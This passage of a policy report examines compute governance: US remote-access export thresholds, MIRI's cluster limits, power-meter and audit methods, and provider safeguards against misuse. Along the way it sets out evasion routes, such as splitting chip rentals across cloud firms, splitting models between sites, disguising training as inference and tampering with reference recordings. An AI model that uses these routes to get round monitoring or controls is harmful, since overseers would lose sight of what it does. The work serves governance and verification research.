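The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, has adopted a threshold that applies to running models as well as training them. For years the United States restricted shipments of advanced chips to China but let Chinese companies rent the same chips abroad. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that BIS decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that cloud computing was not an export.

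BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since November 19, closes much of this gap. Suppliers need a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if they know the center will provide "a significant volume of computing power" to certain companies. These companies or their parent companies are headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

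The exact threshold is more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster. TPP is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 does 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 15,840 and the threshold is about 758 H100s. At 40 percent utilization, 758 H100s could complete a training run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations in 39 days. They could also run about 15,000 agents, at 20 per chip.

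The total includes only the computing a data center provides to restricted customers, so a site with 100,000 chips can serve them without a license if their share stays below the threshold. To stop operators from splitting a large contract among neighboring buildings, the rule also combines the totals of "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. WhiteFibre's two sites would probably count as linked.

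Chips from unconnected suppliers are not added together. A Chinese company could rent about 715 H100s from each of 14 separate cloud companies and control 10,000 without any of the suppliers crossing the threshold. BIS requires suppliers to investigate who directly or indirectly owns their customers, which should make front companies harder to use. But each supplier would be investigating only its own customers, so the combined total would remain unknown even if the Chinese company answered every supplier honestly.

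The rule is also unclear about whether chips used by different restricted customers at one site are added together. BIS refers to providing computing power to "an entity", whereas Morrison Foerster refers to "companies". If two unrelated Chinese companies each rent 500 H100s in the same data center, they exceed the threshold together but not separately. Morrison Foerster recommends that companies use the consultation, which closes in January 2027, to comment on how the total is calculated.

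Whether a license is needed also depends on how the chips are used. BIS wants to keep restricted customers from training or running advanced models that could support weapons development, cyberattacks or disinformation. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops, however many chips they use. A data center that starts serving restricted customers after its chips arrive also needs a license once it passes the threshold.

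An earlier US rule, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, would have used a different total, limiting the chips that many countries could each import. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) gives the cumulative limit for 2025 through 2027 as 790 million TPP per country, about 50,000 H100s. BIS could have doubled the limit for countries that promised to protect the chips. The government never enforced the rule, and BIS has formally withdrawn it.

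The table applies each definition to the government's 10,000 rented chips, assuming that it is the government of a restricted country and that each cloud company's ten sites are linked.

| Definition | Chips added together | Threshold in H100s | Result for the 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues | All chips one entity controls | Thousands, for months | One large cluster |
| MIRI's draft | Chips at one site or on one network | 16 | 200 registered sites, free to run existing models |
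| November 2026 export rule | Restricted customers' chips at linked sites | 758 | No license needed, with 500 chips per cloud company |
| AI Diffusion Rule | All chips exported to a country | About 50,000 | A small part of several countries' totals |

The export rule's threshold is much lower than the one in Baker and colleagues' definition, but the rule would miss an operation that their definition covers. Lowering the rule's threshold further might not help, because the government could rent from more companies and take fewer chips from each.

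### MIRI's memory limit

In April 2026, MIRI changed its definition because the original could be hard to enforce. An evader could collect thousands of chips, divide them into groups below the limit, and train one model across them over ordinary internet connections. The draft already prohibited this, but an inspector who found one group might not be able to prove that it belonged to a network.

MIRI chose 25 gigabits per second because it is slower than the links AI developers use and faster than almost any internet connection outside a data center. To test whether this threshold was enough, one of its researchers built a simulator of training across many small sites. The simulator extrapolates from published experiments to estimate how well such training would work at sizes nobody has tried.

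After the simulations, MIRI added a second limit. A cluster is now also covered if its chips have more than 1,280 GB of fast memory in total, the amount in 16 H100s. MIRI estimates that this limit nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and forces the evader to use five times as many sites.

The effect is greatest for chips with a lot of memory relative to their arithmetic speed. An H200 does arithmetic as fast as an H100 but has 141 GB of memory instead of 80, so the new limit allows nine at one site instead of 16. Since servers usually have eight chips, this means one server instead of two. The change is larger for the H20, which has 96 GB of memory but does arithmetic much more slowly than an H100. The old definition allowed 107 H20s, and the new limit allows only 13.

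### Whether the memory limit hinders inference

MIRI's estimates are for training, where all the sites must keep exchanging updates to one model. Dividing the same chips among more sites makes this exchange harder. Separate copies of a model do not need to exchange updates, so the near-doubling in cost does not directly apply to an operator running them.

The memory limit can still make inference more expensive, because each site needs its own copy of the model and only the remaining memory is available for the agents' context. The next table shows the effect on an operator who moves from 16 H200s per site to 9 and wants to keep running the same number of agents. It assumes that memory for context limits the number of agents and that the models use 4 bits per parameter.

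| Model | Memory for one copy | Left on 16 H200s | Left on 9 H200s | Sites needed | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 billion parameters | 15 GB | 2,241 GB | 1,254 GB | 1.8 times as many | Same number |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 374 GB | 1,882 GB | 895 GB | 2.1 times as many | 1.2 times as many |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 800 GB | 1,456 GB | 469 GB | 3.1 times as many | 1.7 times as many |
| Kimi K3 | 1,400 GB | 856 GB | Does not fit | – | – |

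For V4-Pro, the increase in chips needed is close to MIRI's estimate for training. Small models need almost no extra chips, and a group that already uses H100s is not affected, because 16 H100s have exactly the permitted amount of memory. As developers fit the same abilities into smaller models, the limit will restrict inference less.

The new limit does keep the largest open-weight models, such as Kimi K3, off a single unregistered site, but an operator could try to split a model between two sites. If the first site had to send 7,000 two-byte numbers to the second for every token, 100 agents working at 50 tokens per second each would generate about 0.6 gigabits of traffic per second, far below MIRI's bandwidth limit. The agents would be slower because every token would have to wait for the connection. This would still be illegal, since the two sites would be running a workload together,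 but inspectors could not detect it from bandwidth alone. The new limit also does not count ordinary computer memory, which can hold a model too.

Besides cost, MIRI points to the risk of discovery. It expects secret training to need tens of thousands of sites, each visited by technicians, and thinks that someone would almost certainly report the network or that inspectors would find a link between sites. Inference offers fewer opportunities for discovery. The original influence campaign, with 3,000 H100s, would need only 188 sites of 16 chips. If each site had a 1 in 1,000 chance of exposing the operation within a year, 20,000 sites would make exposure practically certain, but 188 would give only a 17 percent chance. An inspector who found one of the 188 would also see less traffic to other sites than at a training site, because the agents there would mostly be talking to voters.

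MIRI's draft could cover such a campaign more clearly if it adopted Baker and colleagues' test and counted all chips under common control as one cluster. Together, the 188 sites would then far exceed the limit, and the government could not defend itself by arguing that they did separate work. Inspectors would still have to find enough of the sites to show that they had the same owner or took instructions from the same people.

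## What monitoring large aggregations reveals and what it misses

Suppose inspectors have found every large data center and know how many chips each one contains. Using the rates in the earlier worked example, they can calculate that a site with 10,000 H100s could produce up to 10 million tokens per second or run up to 200,000 agents. But they can't tell from the chip count whether the site answers customers' questions, runs research agents for an AI company, writes training data or operates fake accounts for a government. Any of these could keep all 10,000 chips busy day and night, so the total chip-hours could be the same.

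### What power meters can show

Electricity use can help inspectors check whether a site is doing more computing than its operator admits. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute* (2026) derives an upper limit on how much hidden computation, of any kind, could be consistent with a given power reading.

Other researchers use power measurements to tell training from inference. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one H200 and recorded the current while the chip trained and ran 17 open-weight models. Their software distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy. The clearest sign of training came when the chip updated the model's parameters. They also disguised training as inference in four ways, which slowed the training by 28 to 69 percent. With an extra test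 for parameter updates, the software still caught at least 98 percent of the disguised training.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) compared a chip's current with earlier recordings of the work its operator had declared. The system detected all 188 episodes of training hidden between periods of inference, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 10,000 chips would raise about 27,000 false alarms a day. One alarm is too little data to estimate the rate well, but inspectors would clearly need a much lower rate. An operator could also tamper with the reference recordings. Adding 90 seconds of training to about half an hour of recordings made the system miss one kind of hidden training completely.

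A meter on a site's main power supply could detect AI training without a sensor on every chip. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested this idea in a simulation in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*. During a large training run, the chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, so their power draw rises and falls regularly. The simulated meter detected at least 96 percent of the runs that an operator did not try to hide. The best disguise escaped detection for a whole day in up to 13 percent of runs, but it required 93 to 267 percent more computing to train a small model equally well. Nobody has yet confirmed these results in a real data center, where other equipment with a similar rhythm could cause false alarms.

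These meters could help enforce a limit on training. They are much less useful for enforcing a limit on inference, because all three studies treat inference as ordinary permitted work and none tested whether a meter can distinguish research agents from a customer service chatbot. The meters could also miss reinforcement learning if the developer updated the model's parameters at another site.

### Auditing a company's own records

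An AI company can find out what each job on its chips is for, so auditors could work from its records instead. Dean and Larsen propose a four-step process.

1. **Logging.** The company records every job, including the chip-hours it used, the time it ran and the person or account responsible. For research jobs, it also records the code and data, any agent that started the job, and any agents or further jobs that the job started. For inference, it records the model, the number of tokens and whether the output feeds into training. It keeps the text as well, unless it has promised the customer not to store it.
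2. **Sorting.** The company converts the chip-hours into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents. People and AI systems then separate capabilities research from other work. Capabilities research is any work that makes AI more capable, even if it also makes AI safer. It includes generating training data and running agents that help with research. The company also estimates how much of its hardware was idle.
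3. **Disclosure.** The company publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error. It also describes a random sample of, for example, 30 projects that it did not count as capabilities research. Projects that used more computing are more likely to be in the sample.
4. **Outside audit.** An independent auditor verifies the disclosure.

The logs would distinguish several uses that look the same in a chip count. They link each job to the agent that started it, so they could also help a company find unauthorized agents, as long as those agents could not alter the logs.

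In Dean and Larsen's invented example, capabilities research uses 66 percent of a company's computing power, counting customer requests whose results later go into training. After a deliberate slowdown, that share falls to 20 percent, and the share for serving customers reaches 51 percent. They roughly estimate that a cap of 15 percent from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year, though they are not very confident in any detail of the proposal.

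According to Lifland, the auditors would have to check that the computing they can see is used as the company claims, and that there is none they can't see. Dean and Larsen think the basic version of their process is too weak to verify a slowdown, because companies would have a strong incentive to evade a cap. A company could use outside computing for its research, or classify capabilities research as something else. Lifland adds that a model offered to customers could do research whose results then return to the company.

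The random sample would help detect misclassification. If a tenth of the computing labeled as other research were really capabilities research, a sample of 30 projects would have a 96 percent chance of including some of it. If the true share were one percent, the chance would be 26 percent per report, but close to 100 percent over a year with a report every two weeks. The auditor would still have to recognize the project as capabilities research from the company's description.

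Dean and Larsen argue that additional measures could limit the error to about 6 percent, even if companies tried hard to cheat. If this means 6 percent of all the company's computing, one that reports 15 percent for capabilities research might really use 21 percent. That would still be a large cut from 66 percent, so the audit could verify a slowdown. But it could also miss a very large number of agents. OpenAI had 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and 6 percent of that is about 104,000, enough to run 1.6 million digital workers at Epoch AI's median rate.

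AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* suggests that inspectors pick out the jobs that use the most computing and check whether they are capabilities research. This should work well for large experiments and training runs, but less well for research agents, which may each use little computing, or when an operator divides a large job into small ones.

Seferis and Fist argue in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* that cloud companies could probably detect jobs split up to avoid regulation. This is harder if the parts seem to belong to different customers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends assuming that all of a cloud company's customers may be working for one actor. But each cloud company would see only five of the hypothetical government's 100 front companies.

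Even a perfect audit of this kind would put all customer use into one category. It could show that a company used half of its computing to serve customers, but not whether those customers were writing software or hacking into hospitals' computer systems.

### Recording individual workloads

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft by Cankaya published by MIRI, considers an agreement between rivals such as the United States and China. The agreement would allow only approved models and ban certain uses, including covert influence campaigns, fraud and giving unauthorized people help with weapons. According to the draft, knowing how much of a country's computing goes to inference would reveal very little about whether it was following these rules.

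Cankaya considers the secret use of an approved model for a banned purpose the hardest violation to detect, because the chips, the model and the amount of inference could all match what the operator had declared. Cankaya therefore wants inspectors to be able to identify every computation a model performs. A system that could catch this kind of misuse should also be able to catch unapproved models and secret training.

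This conflicts less with Dean and Larsen's proposal than it seems to. Their audit would measure how much computing goes to research at companies that regulators and courts could punish for a false report, while Cankaya assumes that a government and all its companies may be lying together. Computing totals could also be accurate enough to verify a slowdown without helping to enforce a ban on particular uses.

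In Cankaya's design, devices inside the data center intercept the traffic between servers. For each piece of data, they calculate a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. The inspectors receive only the hashes, and the operator keeps the data. In the fuller version of Cankaya's overview, the operator also keeps a list of what each piece is supposed to be, such as the answer to a particular request. The inspectors later choose a random sample, and the operator puts the corresponding data into a sealed computer system. The system compares the data with the hashes and repeats the computation to check that the declared model produced the output. It then reports only what both sides have agreed to disclose.

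The design would protect customers' text from foreign inspectors, but the operator would have to store that text or be able to recreate it, which would be hard to reconcile with some companies' promises not to keep customer data. Software would also have to read a sample of private requests to decide whether they broke the rules. The operator would be letting a rival state install equipment next to its most valuable secrets.

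The equipment would include the interception devices, separate computers for the checks, and sensors for hidden radio or sound signals. Cankaya doubts that tamper-proof seals alone can stop a capable state, so cameras or guards would have to watch the equipment constantly. Cankaya expects governments and companies to accept the system only if it costs less than 10 percent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 percent. For 10,000 H100s, at the 2025 price of $500,000 for 16, those limits are about $31 million and $3 million. These limits are goals, and the actual cost is unknown because nobody has built the full system.

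Random sampling keeps the number of checks manageable. Cankaya argues that it can also deter a state that wants to keep its cheating secret, because a single discovery could expose it. For deterrence to work, the likelihood of detection multiplied by the harm the state would suffer if caught only has to exceed what it expects to gain. A mismatch could also come from a hardware fault or a software error. Both sides would need to agree beforehand on how to investigate mismatches, or a cheating state could blame a malfunction.

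How well sampling works depends on the kind of misuse. Suppose a provider handles 10 million requests a day and inspectors check 1,000 of them at random. The network of 10,000 fake accounts described earlier, with its 500,000 posts a day, would contribute about 50 requests to each day's sample, but someone who read those posts one at a time might see only ordinary political opinions. If a person sought help with a weapon, a single request could be enough to reveal the purpose. But someone who sent 20 such requests a day would have only a 1 in 500 chance of appearing in a given day's sample and about an even chance of appearing over a year, so inspectors may not find the requests in time.

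### When a small misuser uses a large provider

A person who asks a hosted model for help with a weapon uses chips that inspectors already know about. If the answers come to 10 million tokens over a year, they make up about one in every 700 million tokens that OpenAI produces, by Epoch AI's median estimate. Inspectors couldn't detect this use from the number of chips or the power draw. But the provider has the person's account and payment details and, at least briefly, the text of the requests.

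Proposals to give cloud providers a role in enforcement began with training. Researchers first proposed that the US government require cloud companies to verify the identity of customers who develop advanced AI. In 2024, as Ansari recounts, Lennart Heim and colleagues expanded this role so that cloud companies would secure computing systems, keep records, verify what customers told them and help enforce the rules. A company that rents a large cluster for training is easy to single out, whereas inference consists of a huge number of small requests, many of them sent by software.

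Ansari reviewed 20 ways of governing AI at the inference stage, including counting each customer's tokens, checking identities, filtering outputs, limiting the number of requests and suspending accounts. Fifteen already have a commercial basis, meaning that at least one major provider uses the underlying technology. Two could be ready in two to three years, two need more research, and one, measuring the energy used by each request, is speculative. A commercial basis does not mean that a method is reliable enough for regulators. For example, providers already report how their models perform on tests of dangerous capabilities, but outsiders mostly have to trust those reports.

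The methods work best against users with few resources. Ansari rates 13 of the 20 as adequate against them, six against moderately capable users, and three against highly capable users such as intelligence services. These are one researcher's judgments. A second person rated how ready seven of the methods were for use and agreed with Ansari on five.

Identity checks make it harder for someone to return after a provider closes their account, and they give the police a name to start from. But for most users, providers verify an account rather than a person. The distillation campaigns against Claude showed that a determined group can get past such checks. Comparing accounts can still expose a group like this, but it doesn't help find someone working alone with one account.

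Rate limits do little to stop a person who needs only a few answers. In May 2026, Anthropic's lowest paid tier allowed 50 requests per minute, or up to 72,000 a day. The limits are more useful against large campaigns, because their operators must open more accounts or pay for a higher tier.

Content filters are the most direct protection because they can block a dangerous answer before the user receives it. If a filter misses something, investigators depend on the logs. Ansari reports that OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default and lets approved customers opt out of having their content stored. Google normally keeps them for 90 days. For some of the most capable models, including Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, Google stores requests and answers for 60 days, even if the model's developer would not. Someone who spread their questions over a year could therefore avoid having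 them all on record at once.

Ansari compares this role to that of banks, which must identify their customers and report suspicious payments. That system covers more than 200 jurisdictions, took 30 years to build and depends on governments sharing information. An equivalent for AI would raise greater privacy concerns, because a conversation reveals far more than a payment. Ansari considers monitoring individual requests legally closer to surveilling communications than to financial reporting, and it is unclear how much of this monitoring existing privacy laws would allow.

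An international agreement could avoid some of this by requiring providers to run the checks themselves and letting inspectors test whether the checks work. For example, inspectors could open accounts under false names and send requests that a good filter should block. Monitoring large data centers would show officials which companies provide enough inference to need such rules.

### Where neither inspectors nor providers can see the misuse

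Provider safeguards protect against a state only when the state is a customer. Ansari finds none of the 20 methods adequate against a highly capable state that runs the models itself. Seventeen are inadequate because the state can switch off filters, falsify records and ignore limits on its own systems. The other three offer partial protection: running a model inside secure hardware that confirms what it is doing, digitally signing an agent's actions, and limiting the number of requests.

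Request limits seem unlikely to provide even partial protection. A state with 10,000 chips and an open-weight model could operate at a large scale without the commercial platform that Ansari argues it would need. Power meters and Cankaya's devices are more promising because they depend less on the operator's honesty, but they require the state to let inspectors into the data center.

The table shows what outsiders could normally learn about someone misusing a model if inspectors visit only large sites and don't have a system like Cankaya's.

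| Where the model runs | What inspectors can see | What the provider can see |
|---|---|---|
| On the developer's service | The data center | The account, the requests and the answers |
| On another company's service, with open weights | The data center | The same, if the company checks |
| On chips the user rents, with open weights | The data center, if it is large | The customer and the number of chips |
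| In a state's own large data center | The site and its power use | The state is the provider |
| On the user's own server, with open weights | Nothing | There is no outside provider |

A company that hosts an open-weight model can still check its customers and filter the model's answers. These controls work even if someone has fine-tuned the model to remove its own safeguards, because the company's filter can be a separate program. Someone who rents bare chips avoids the filter, and the cloud company knows who is paying but usually does not see the requests or know which model is running.

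A user could also avoid relying on one cloud company. Ansari describes networks that split a single request among computers owned by different people in different countries. Each computer handles only a fragment of the work, so its owner may not be able to tell what the request was about.

Ansari concludes that governments would have to fall back on controlling the chips when a model runs entirely on someone's own hardware. But a capable open-weight model can fit on a server too small to require registration under MIRI's draft, and only the owner would have any record of the requests.
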